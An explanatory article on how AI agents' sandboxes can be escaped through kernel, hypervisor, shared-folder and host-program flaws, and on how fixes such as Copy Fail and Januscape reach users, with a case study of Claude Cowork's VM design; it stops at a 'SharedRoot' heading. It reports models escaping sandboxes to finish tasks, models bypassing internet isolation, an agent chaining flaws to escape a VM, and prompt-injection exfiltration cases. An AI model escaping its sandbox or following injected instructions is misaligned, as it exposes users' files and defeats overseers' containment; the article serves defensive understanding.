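# How AI agents running on a user's computer can escape their sandbox through kernel and hypervisor flaws, and how vendors respond

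## What is an agent sandbox, and what counts as escaping one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. Many agents act by writing and running small programs. An agent sandbox is a restricted environment where those programs can use certain files, software and network connections but cannot reach the rest of the machine. Some companies run the sandbox in their own data centres. Others run it on the user's computer, where a sandbox failure can expose the user's documents, saved passwords and other software.

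### Sorting a folder of invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename three hundred invoices by date and supplier, then enter the totals in a spreadsheet. When the AI company Anthropic launched Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, it advertised similar tasks, including sorting and renaming downloads and making a list of expenses from screenshots (*Cowork*, 2026). The model writes a short program, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next one. If some invoices are in an unusual format, the agent may download a library to read them, which means that code written by a third party runs as well.

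Without a sandbox, these programs normally run with the user's own permissions. They can open the invoices, but also the tax returns in the next folder or the keys to the user's cloud accounts, so even an honest mistake can do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that this happened most often when people ran Codex, the company's coding agent, with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder in order to define a temporary directory, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

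The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and permissions. To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel checks the program's rights before opening the file. An operating system's root account has full rights over that system.

The agent's programs could instead run in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own kernel. The real computer and its operating system are the host, and the system inside the VM is the guest. The hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and keeps them apart from the host. In the broad sense, it includes the programs that imitate disks, network cards and other devices for the guest.

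A new guest contains no invoices, so the user has to give it access to some, usually through a shared folder, which is a host folder that is visible inside the guest. Code in the guest can then rename the invoices, and the new names appear on the host, but the code cannot see the tax returns in a neighboring folder. Security engineers call it privilege escalation when code gains rights that nobody gave it. The code might even become root in the guest and control everything in the guest's own system, but root in the guest is not root on the host, so the tax returns would still be out of reach. Because the user shared the invoices, the code can overwrite or delete all of them unless the share is read-only.

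### Three kinds of boundary

A VM is one of several ways to hold the agent's code, and each depends on different software.

The lightest method runs the code on the host's kernel and adds rules about what it may do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Containers, which are isolated groups of processes that share the host's kernel, build on similar kernel features. Lighter designs are faster and more convenient. Wang and Zheng (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds of added start-up time for *Sandlock*, a rule-based sandbox for Linux. They object that containers and microVMs bring extra privileges, disk images to maintain and slower starts.

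The weakness is that the agent's code still sends its system calls to the same kernel that guards the user's files. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such code as "only one system call away from host compromise". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on running agents in large container systems, also concludes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape a standard container. Engineers can block the system calls a program does not need, but ordinary software needs many. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. A filter strict enough to shield the kernel would break much of the software an agent might install, and nobody can list in advance what the invoice agent will need.

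A container also depends on the software around it. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents a test of container escapes with scenarios at three layers: the kernel, the runtime that starts containers, and the orchestration software that manages them. Some scenarios involve only a careless setting, such as a container with too many privileges.

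With a full VM, the agent's code sends its system calls to the guest's kernel. Agache and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, stress that this design treats the guest's kernel as untrusted, so an attacker who takes it over completely still faces the hypervisor. Virtualization hardware does not make the sandbox safe by itself, because the attacker may still escape through a flaw in the hypervisor or in the parts of the host's kernel it relies on. That is still a lot of software. In 2020 QEMU, a widely used program that imitates a computer's hardware, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 imitated devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs VMs, added another 120,000 lines. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that device imitation inside the host's kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and just as dangerous when it contains a bug.

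A microVM keeps the separate kernel but removes most of the emulated devices, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020 and gave the guest a network card, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. Amazon also runs the Firecracker process inside a second sandbox that allows it only 24 system calls, so an attacker who takes over Firecracker from the guest still has to escape that sandbox.

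| Boundary | Where the agent's system calls go | Software that must have no exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules or a container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the code that applies the rules; for a container, also its runtime and management software |
| Full VM | A guest kernel | The hypervisor, with all its imitated devices, and the parts of the host's kernel it uses |
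| MicroVM | A guest kernel, often a reduced one | A much smaller hypervisor, with few imitated devices, and the parts of the host's kernel it uses |

Firecracker is small partly because it gives the guest virtual disks but no shared folders. File systems are large and complex, and sharing them would open more of the host's kernel to the guest. This choice suits Amazon's servers better than a user's laptop, where an invoice agent needs to work in the user's own folder. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on the Mac, notes that shared folders are common in sandboxes of this kind. A local microVM with a shared folder contains code that Firecracker deliberately omits, so the 2020 line count is a poor guide to how much a guest can attack there.

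Some products fall between these types. gVisor places a substitute kernel, written in a memory-safe language, between the code and the host. The substitute handles the code's system calls and makes only a limited set of system calls to the host's kernel. Its developers say that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to escape.

Vendors do not treat all these boundaries equally. Microsoft lists the virtual machine as a security boundary in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix. It excludes Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, when the parties sharing a machine may be hostile, and tells customers in that position to use containers that run inside VMs. It is less clear how rules such as Seatbelt rank. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but thinks the comparison with Seatbelt needs a separate study, because the answer depends on which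 attacks one considers.

### Why the sandbox must assume hostile code

Anthropic sorts the dangers of an agent into three groups: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse can be malicious or careless. Examples include asking the agent to get round an annoying check and running a destructive command that the user does not understand. Model misbehaviour is when the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, apparently to be helpful. External attackers work through whatever the agent reads or connects to. Their typical method is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain text that no human reader notices, telling the agent to collect the other invoices and send them elsewhere.

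The job of an agent like the invoice agent includes running code that nobody has reviewed, so an attacker who wants to run code in its sandbox only has to influence what the agent writes or downloads. An ordinary web server runs code that its owner chose. To run anything else there, an attacker must first exploit a flaw in that code, and the sandbox matters only after the attacker has succeeded.

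Training makes this harder but does not rule it out. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Someone who can send many invoices gets many attempts. A harmful request is even harder for the model to recognize when it comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Asking a human to approve each step gives limited protection, since users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

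Prasakis therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the cause. Agache and colleagues made the same assumption about the code in each microVM when they designed Amazon's service. The assumption matters because a control that the guest's kernel enforces may fail as soon as hostile code becomes root in the guest, while a control in the hypervisor or on the host can keep working.

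Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users who answered an online survey by Prasakis ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts and his university, and he regards the result as anecdotal.

### What counts as an escape

A sandbox escape happens when code in a sandbox reads, changes or runs something outside it that the designers meant to forbid. This definition can be hard to apply because the designers' intent is often unclear. Willison, while praising Anthropic's account, complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.

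If the invoice agent's code opens a tax return on the host, outside the shared folder, it has escaped the sandbox, even if none of its code ran outside the guest. This kind of escape may not require a kernel or hypervisor flaw. Anthropic warns about links, which are small files that point to other locations. If the host software checks a link's own path before working out where the link leads, the agent's code can use a link inside the shared folder to open a file outside it.

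Running code on the host is usually worse, because the code has the rights of the host process that launched it, often the user's own rights, and may keep running after the sandbox has closed. An attacker can also run code on the host without a kernel flaw. MITRE's *Escape to Host*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of an attacker who changes an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox.

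Getting past a network restriction is a different kind of failure. Many sandboxes have an outbound filter, which limits the network destinations the sandbox may contact. Code that defeats the filter can send the invoices to a stranger or attack other machines without touching the host's files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. People call both kinds of failure a sandbox escape, but specialists separate them. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* rates host isolation and network isolation on separate scales, with a third for the tools a model may use. Protecting the host does not protect the network, or the reverse. Code in a VM with no flaws can still leak every invoice in the shared folder if the network connection is open, and code in a VM with no network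 can still take over the host through a hypervisor flaw.

An attack on a hypervisor can also partly succeed. Google (2024) offered rewards only for zero-days, vulnerabilities with no fix yet, that let a guest attack the host through KVM: $250,000 for a full VM escape, $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for the ability to read anywhere in it, and $20,000 for denial of service, such as a crash. Crashing the host does harm, but it doesn't give the guest access to the user's files or let it run programs on the host.

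An agent can also do harm without escaping. It may delete all three hundred invoices, which the user had given it access to. It may call a local tool server, a program that gives an agent extra tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Such a server is designed to run on the host, and what it does there for the agent is an escape only if the designers meant to forbid it. Data can also leave by a permitted route. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The outbound filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's own service was an approved destination, and the company wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly."

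The cause of a sandbox failure should be considered separately from its effect. The links and the altered configuration are design mistakes that a kernel update would not fix. A flaw in the hypervisor or the host's kernel can let code out of a VM even when the design is sound. A flaw in the guest's kernel can give the agent's code root access in the guest, which is privilege escalation but, in a VM, not yet an escape. The same flaw in the kernel beneath a container can give the code control of the host, because a container shares the host's kernel.

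## How does a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor become a way out?

The table lists four ways for code to leave a sandbox. It also lists the guest kernel flaw, which can make another way out usable but is not an escape by itself.

| Way out | Boundary crossed | What the attacker needs first | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel flaw under a container | Container to host | Code in the container that can reach the faulty feature | Often root on the host | Update the host's kernel |
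| Guest kernel flaw | Ordinary user to root, inside the guest | Code running in the guest | Root in the guest; harm to the host only through what guest root can already reach | Update the guest's kernel and share less with the guest |
| Flaw in a simulated device or networking library | Guest to a hypervisor process on the host | Usually root in the guest | The rights of that process | Update the hypervisor or library; remove the device |
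| Flaw in host kernel code that works for the guest | Guest to the host's kernel | Usually root in the guest, plus access to the faulty feature | A crash, or full control of the host | Update the host's kernel; turn the feature off |
| Host program that acts on the agent's files | Shared folder to host program | Permission to write in the folder | Often code running with the user's rights | Change the host program or protect the files |

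### Where the flaws come from

Most of the Linux kernel and QEMU is written in C, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory it has reserved and overwrites whatever lies next to it. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a block after giving it back, so it may read or change data that now belongs to something else. An attacker who can influence the misplaced data can sometimes take over the program, which in a kernel can mean the whole system. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a paper on reproducing known Linux flaws, notes that a single bug can compromise everything because the kernel's file systems, networking and device drivers all belong to one large program.

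Such bugs can go unnoticed for years. Pebblebed researcher Jenny Guanni Qu studied 125,183 Linux kernel bugs from two decades and found that developers took 2.1 years on average to discover one, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*. A buffer overflow in networking code lasted the longest, at 20.7 years. The study includes bugs of every kind, many of which are no use to an attacker.

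Several of the flaws found in 2026 come from shortcuts that make kernels fast. To avoid copying data, a kernel lets different programs share one piece of memory and makes a private copy only when one of them needs to change it. If the kernel copies too late or too little, the change reaches the shared original. A hypervisor also keeps records of how the guest has arranged its memory, because working this out each time would be slow. The guest can rearrange its memory at any time, and if the hypervisor fails to update a record, that record may point to memory that now has another use.

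Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the project's guide to its vulnerability identifiers, notes that any one system uses only a small part of the kernel's source code, so many published flaws do not matter to it. But a flaw in a feature that nobody on the machine uses can still be dangerous if a program in the sandbox can request that feature. Three of the features behind the flaws described below are an interface for encryption, a tool for rewriting network packets, and support for running one VM inside another, none of which an agent needs for a task like renaming invoices.

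### A flaw in the kernel beneath a container

Researchers at the security firm Theori published a Linux flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the flaw is in a module that offers encryption to ordinary programs, and it affects kernels released since 2017. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in an area called the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. A program with no special rights could misuse the encryption module to change four bytes in the cached copy of any file it could read. If that file was a program that always runs as root, the attacker could change what it did and become root. The kernel developers fixed the flaw by making the module write its output to separate memory again.

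A container shares the host's kernel and page cache, so CERT/CC warns that attackers may use Copy Fail to escape from one. The lasting fix is to install a new kernel on the host. Until then, the operator can set the container's system-call filter to block connections to the encryption interface, which causes little disruption if the software inside does not need that interface. But a filter helps only against features that someone has thought to block, and before April few people had reason to worry about this one.

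Containers can also fail when the kernel is sound. The *Leaky Vessels* flaw (CVE-2024-21626) was in runc, a program that starts containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how runc left open a reference to a host folder, which a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files. The fix was an update to runc, and updating the kernel would not have helped.

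### A flaw in the guest's kernel

If the code runs Copy Fail inside a VM, it attacks the guest's kernel and becomes root in the guest. CERT/CC states that the flaw cannot directly give the attacker access to the host, because the VM has its own memory and page cache.

The same reasoning applies to CVE-2026-46331, also called "pedit COW", which the kernel project published on 16 June 2026. It lies in traffic control, the part of Linux that schedules and alters network packets. One of its actions, pedit, rewrites chosen bytes in a packet. The packet's contents may be in memory that the kernel also uses for something else, such as the page cache, so the kernel has to make a private copy before editing them, which is called copy-on-write (the "COW" in the name).

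According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46331* (2026), which reproduces the kernel project's description, the code calculated how much to copy only once, before it began a list of edits. The calculation left out an offset that is determined only during the edits, so an edit could land outside the copied part and change memory that was still shared. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-008 Traffic Control Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that a user with a local account could corrupt the page cache and become root. The repaired code determines where each edit will go, then makes sure that range has been copied. It also checks the arithmetic for numbers too large to handle.

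The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, but the harm it does depends on where the faulty kernel runs. On an ordinary Linux computer, it gives a local user full control. If the kernel runs containers, the flaw may also help code escape from them, although Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* noted that nobody had yet published an exploit for such an escape. In a VM, it gives the attacker root in the guest, which endangers the host only if guest root can already reach something valuable there. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, guest root could write to the host's file system through a connection that only root was supposed to use, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reported.

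A design like that needs two repairs. The first is a new guest kernel, which closes this way to become root, though the next guest kernel flaw will open another. The second is to reduce what guest root can reach on the host, which also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Root in the guest also matters because attacks on the hypervisor often require it. An ordinary user in the guest cannot send arbitrary requests to simulated hardware or rearrange the guest's memory. An attacker can therefore use a flaw in the guest kernel to gain root, then attack the hypervisor. If the designers let the agent act as root so that it can install software, the attacker doesn't need the guest kernel flaw.

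### A flaw in a simulated device

*From virtio-snd 0-day to hypervisor escape*, a report by the security firm OtterSec, explains that QEMU's code for simulated hardware runs in a process on the host. When a guest sends data to its simulated sound card, the data goes to a program on the user's computer. If that program mishandles the data, the guest may be able to change the program's memory and then control what the program does.

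OtterSec's researchers found a buffer overflow of this kind in QEMU's virtual sound card. They built a reliable escape from it, even though they could not choose the bytes that spilled over. Engineers often dismiss such bugs as able only to cause a crash. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites earlier overflows in QEMU's virtual Cirrus graphics card and NE2000 network card. All three flaws were in devices that a sandbox for invoices could do without or replace with something simpler.

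Networking is harder to remove. QEMU can connect a guest to the network through libslirp, a library that runs inside the QEMU process and relays the guest's traffic. In CVE-2026-9539, libslirp miscalculated how much data to read when it handled an unusual kind of network message. A guest user with root, or with permission to build packets by hand, could use the error to read gigabytes of the host process's memory, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-9539*. Version 4.9.2 of libslirp fixed it. The flaw lets an attacker read memory but not change it, which helps explain its middling severity score of 6.5. Such a leak can still be one step in an escape, because an attacker often has to learn where a process's data lies before changing it to take over the process.

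An attacker who takes over QEMU gets the rights of the QEMU process. If the user started the VM from an ordinary account, those rights may include access to all the user's documents. A second sandbox around the process, like the one Amazon puts around Firecracker, can limit the damage.

### A flaw in the host kernel's work for the guest

KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so a second sandbox around QEMU offers little protection against flaws in KVM. The main KVM flaw of 2026 was Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim first demonstrated through Google's reward programme for attacks on KVM. According to the security firm SecPod, the flaw had been in Linux since about August 2010.

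The flaw concerns memory addresses. A guest's kernel assigns them as if it ran on a real computer, and the processor normally translates them into addresses on the host. But when a guest runs VMs of its own, which is called nested virtualization, KVM has to build extra translation tables in software, called shadow page tables. KVM must keep these consistent with tables that the guest can change.

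According to *CVE-2026-53359 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, KVM could reuse an old record for a new purpose after certain changes by the guest, because it compared the memory address in the record but not the type of page. When KVM later deleted the page, it left a reference to it in place. Other kernel code could then follow that reference into memory that KVM had already given back, which is a use-after-free in the most privileged part of the host. The fix added one condition, so that KVM now reuses a record only when both the address and the type match, according to the University of Michigan's notice to computer users, *Januscape Linux flaw*.

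The attacker needs root in the guest and a host that allows nested virtualization. With both, the attacker can crash the host and may be able to run code on it. As of Ubuntu's 11 July notice, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), the public demonstration only crashed the host, though some reports claimed that a full exploit existed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists two severity scores, its own 7.8 and an 8.8 from cve.org, the public CVE catalogue. Red Hat's score is lower because it considers the attack complex and cve.org does not.

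The *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) from Cozystack, a platform for running VMs, warned that the protections around each VM process would not stop the attack, because the guest reaches the faulty code through an interface that every VM has to use. Turning off nested virtualization, which lets a VM run other VMs inside it, does stop the attack, even on an old kernel. Few people who run an office agent in a VM need this feature.

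Januscape also resulted from an incomplete fix. Developers had already fixed CVE-2026-46113, in which KVM failed to detect that an address had changed, but they left a closely related error involving the type of page. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, cites earlier research in which incomplete fixes made up 12% of all security fixes.

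A third flaw, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), came to light in the same shadow-table code in August. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-64561*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, the underlying mistake dates to 2008 but became seriously harmful only in 2020, when developers added a rule about which pages could appear on a list that the old code broke. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Kim's exploit for Zapscape could run commands on the host as root, again where the host exposed nested virtualization to the guest. After three such flaws in one year, leaving nested virtualization off is safer than waiting for each fix.

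These flaws do not let code out of a VM on a Mac or a Windows computer, because KVM is part of Linux and those systems use other hypervisors. Januscape also affects only Intel and AMD processors. But the same kind of flaw can occur outside KVM, because any host kernel that manages memory or carries network packets for a guest takes input from that guest. An error in the code that handles this input can give the guest control of the host.

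### A host program that trusts the agent's files

An agent's code can also escape when the kernel and hypervisor work correctly. Suppose the agent is allowed to write to a project folder that the user also opens in a code editor. Many development tools read settings from the project folder, and some settings name a program for the tool to start. If the agent changes such a setting, the editor may run the agent's program on the host with the user's permissions. The sandbox allows the agent to write the file by design, and the editor treats the file as if the user had written it.

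Two flaws in Claude Code that Rashidi checked against the National Vulnerability Database show how this kind of trust goes wrong, although the dangerous files came with a downloaded project, not from the agent. Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a project before working on it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536, severity 8.8). In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could make Claude Code send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted it (CVE-2026-21852, severity 7.5). Anthropic fixed both flaws by updating Claude Code.

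Rashidi compares the first flaw to a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program acts on something before checking it, or the thing changes between the check and the action. Links inside a shared folder, which Anthropic warns about, can cause a similar error.

Security contests have begun to cover such flaws. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor as targets. The organizers excluded model jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that worked only with the agent's permission checks turned off. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. The Next Web reported in July that researchers outside the contest had also escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI without breaking the sandboxes themselves.

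A kernel update does not fix these flaws. Either the host program's developers must stop it from acting on files from the sandbox until the user agrees, or the sandbox's developers must stop the agent from writing to files that control what the host program does.

### How a fix reaches the user's machine

A fix for the Linux kernel first goes into the main development version, which Linus Torvalds maintains. Developers then copy it into the stable and long-term branches, which receive repairs but few new features. Distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat adapt those branches, or select individual fixes from them, and build packages for their users. Each computer then has to install the package and normally restart. *Patch-to-PoC* cites research in which the copying alone often took dozens of days, and some fixes stayed out of a distribution's kernel for more than half a year because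 somebody had overlooked them. The fix's source code is public during that time, so attackers can study it to find the flaw.

The kernel's security team does not warn distributions that an important fix is coming. Greg KH (2026) explained in a mailing-list message, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, that the team finds the right developer and gets the fix into Torvalds's version as quickly as possible. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," he wrote. The team makes no announcements to anyone, even if it has seen a working exploit.

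Copy Fail shows how this policy can leave distributions with little indication that a fix is urgent. According to a notice from UCLA (2026), the researchers reported the flaw on 23 March and the fix went into the main version on 1 April, but the flaw received a CVE only on 22 April. The researchers announced it a week later. Distributions had had four weeks to pick up the fix by then, and a reliable exploit was public within 24 hours of the announcement.

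Greg KH argued that distributions did have a signal, since the kernel project had given this CVE a severity score, which it rarely does. Solar Designer (2026), writing for the security project Openwall in *CVE-2026-31431*, checked how useful that signal was. As of 25 April, the project had scored 168 CVEs from 7.1 to 9.8, and Copy Fail had 7.8. Neither the score nor the explanation beside it suggested that an exploit was about to appear. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to give distributions about a week's private notice of the few flaws it knows will attract attention. Researchers can give that notice themselves, but the security firm Qualys had said in March that it would stop doing so for kernel flaws because the kernel team's rules differ so much from those of the distributions' private list.

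#### Too many labels, and some missing ones

According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often not evident when developers fix it. The project therefore assigns a CVE to any fix that might matter for security, but only once the fix is in a stable kernel. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) counts an average of 14 new kernel CVEs a day under this policy, compared with about 84 a year between 2006 and 2018. It also finds that developers do not choose which fixes to copy into older branches by their severity ratings in the National Vulnerability Database.

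The kernel developers advise taking every change in a stable release rather than picking out individual fixes. Distributions with long support periods exist partly because their customers do not want that much change. These distributions have to decide which fixes are important, often when the labels are wrong or missing.

Even with its broad policy, the kernel project misses some fixes, and its documentation tells users to assume that some changes without a CVE may be relevant. An incorrect description can also slow a fix down. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* described the possible effects of Zapscape as instability or denial of service, but Kim's exploit went well beyond that. Debian fixed the libslirp flaw in version 13 but postponed the fix in version 12 as a "minor issue". SUSE, another distribution, rated the flaw moderate and listed its work as pending.

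Postponing the fix for a memory leak is reasonable if the leak is considered alone, but harder to justify when an attacker has a second flaw. In an August test described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an AI agent escaped from a VM on a fully updated Debian 12 computer by combining the postponed flaw with another libslirp bug, whose published fix had no CVE.

#### Two fixes on their way downstream

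Distributions handled CVE-2026-46331 at very different speeds. Red Hat's *Bug 2479492 (CVE-2026-46331)* (2026) was opened on 18 May, four weeks before the kernel project published the CVE. Red Hat released its first updates on 19 June, for versions 8 and 10 of its main system. Updates for version 9 followed on 22 June and for the container platform OpenShift on 30 June.

Ubuntu first told users how to disable the faulty module. Its engineer Cengiz Can (2026) posted fixes for several releases to the kernel team's mailing list on 10 July, more than three weeks after the CVE appeared. The original fix worked unchanged on the newest release, but Can used AI to help adapt it for four older ones. He described the impact as data corruption and possible denial of service, although Ubuntu had already told users that the flaw could give an attacker root access.

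Copying changes between branches can spread flaws as well as fixes. The faulty pedit code arrived in Linux 5.18, and developers also copied it into older branches, the oldest of which received it in version 4.19.244. When the kernel project updated its MITRE record on 19 June, it listed fixed versions in the 6.12, 6.18, 7.0 and 7.1 branches but none in the older ones. Debian's *CVE-2026-46331* later listed a repaired kernel for Debian 12, which uses the 6.1 branch.

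According to SecPod, the Januscape fix entered the main kernel on 19 June and the stable branches on 4 July. For those 15 days, anyone who followed kernel development could read the fix before any stable kernel contained it. Kim published the details on 6 July. On 11 July, Arnold still listed the fix as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. Cozystack had the same problem with Talos, the small Linux distribution its platform uses, which had not yet built a system image with the kernel project's fix. Arnold and Cozystack both told users to turn off nested virtualization in the meantime.

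Even a finished package may not reach every computer running the distribution. Debian publishes urgent fixes in a separate security archive and adds them to its main archive later. At one stage, Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* listed Debian 12 and 13 as fixed in the security archive but still vulnerable in the main one. A computer that used only the main archive could therefore install every available update and remain exposed.

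#### The last step

Users cannot easily tell whether they have a particular fix, because a distribution may add it to an older kernel without adopting the version number of the kernel project's fixed release. The University of Michigan therefore told people to check the package's changelog rather than rely on the kernel's version number. The university promised to patch the servers it manages, but people who run VMs on their own machines had to do the patching themselves.

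Regularly updated devices can also lack a fix for months. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux flaws on Android phones, examined fixes that had reached the relevant Android kernel branches without any sign that they mattered for security. Google's Pixel phones received them 153 to 192 days later, after four or five firmware releases that left them out. Some of those releases did not change the kernel.

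Like a phone, a local VM that runs an agent often depends on a vendor for kernel fixes. The guest has its own kernel, which often comes in an image that the agent's vendor built. Updating macOS, Windows or Linux on the host doesn't update that kernel. The user has to wait for the vendor to notice the fix, build a new image and deliver it, and then has to start a new VM from it.

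## What happened when Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer?

Users of Claude Cowork depend on Anthropic in this way because local sessions run the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine (VM) that the company supplies. On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI published a way out of the VM on a Mac, called SharedRoot. It combined a flaw in the VM's kernel with a file share that covered the Mac's whole file system. Three weeks earlier, the security company Armadin had published a way into Cowork's VM on Windows from the host computer. Headlines described both as sandbox escapes, although Armadin's method enters the VM rather than leaving it.

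### The local design

Claude Code's users are mostly developers, and Anthropic first relied on them to approve risky commands. Anthropic did not expect that to work for Cowork, because few office workers can judge whether a shell command is safe. The company wanted a boundary that would stay in place whatever the user approved.

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a full VM. It used Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows, the hypervisors supplied with those systems. The guest had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. When the user connected a folder, it appeared inside the guest next to a folder of Claude's own settings, and Anthropic wrote that "nothing else on the host is visible". Hostile code could still damage the connected folder, but the design was meant to keep it from reaching anything else, at least until the user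 connected Cowork to other services.

Cowork can share a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. Employers can also restrict which folders their staff may connect.

Cowork keeps its login credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and they never enter the VM. The VM receives a limited-rights token that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can cancel it without cancelling the user's own login. This protects the user's Anthropic account, but not the keys that other programs leave in ordinary files on the host. For those, the user relies on the limits on what the VM can access.

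Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two work from outside the guest's kernel, so they should still work if an attacker becomes root in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept minimal because it expected to rely mainly on the outer two. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists the outbound filter, the limits on system calls and the separation between sessions among the controls that the VM enforces itself. After files got past the filter with an attacker's access key, Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the VM's token. Code with root in the guest may be able to disable or avoid controls like these.

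Keeping the inner controls light is reasonable if the outer ones work, but it leaves little protection if the outer ones contain a mistake.

### What Anthropic moved out of the VM

The agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next step and carries it out. In the first version of Cowork, it ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user. Anthropic saw this as a security advantage because no process outside the VM could let a command run outside it. Claude Code does have a process outside its sandbox that decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command unsandboxed.

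With the agent loop inside the VM, Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop and the local tool servers to the host and left code execution in the VM. The tool servers had been hard to audit inside the VM, and VM updates broke software they needed. Some also had to connect to other programs on the user's computer, such as databases, and could never have run in the VM.

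| Part of Cowork | First design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Guest | Host |
| Shell commands and code that Claude writes | Guest | Guest |
| Claude's own tools for reading and writing files | Guest | Host, under the application's permission rules |
| Local tool servers | Guest, except those that needed programs on the host | Host |
| Cowork's login credentials | Host | Host |

The VM still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach, so Anthropic judged that moving the agent loop out of the VM had little effect on security. But Claude's file tools and web requests no longer go through the VM. They depend on permission checks in the desktop application, which apply the user's choice of folders and the employer's network settings. If those checks contain a mistake, the hypervisor can't block the file tools from reaching the user's files.

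Anthropic avoided the danger of running shell commands and code on the host when the VM is unavailable. Cowork blocks them until the VM recovers, while the file and web tools keep working, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

The move matters more for local tool servers, since the VM no longer contains them at all. Anthropic treats them like other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow, if any. That comparison is only partly fair, because even a tool server that isn't malicious may receive harmful requests from an agent that has just read a malicious invoice.

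Pluto Security calls the outbound network controls well designed but points out that Claude's web search bypasses them entirely, which Anthropic documents. Pluto Security recommends that administrators turn web search off unless their staff need it. It also says that Claude's browser integration is outside the sandbox.

During the migration, organizations that had joined in Cowork's research preview still used the older design. Both the older and newer designs ran Claude's code inside the virtual machine.

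### SharedRoot

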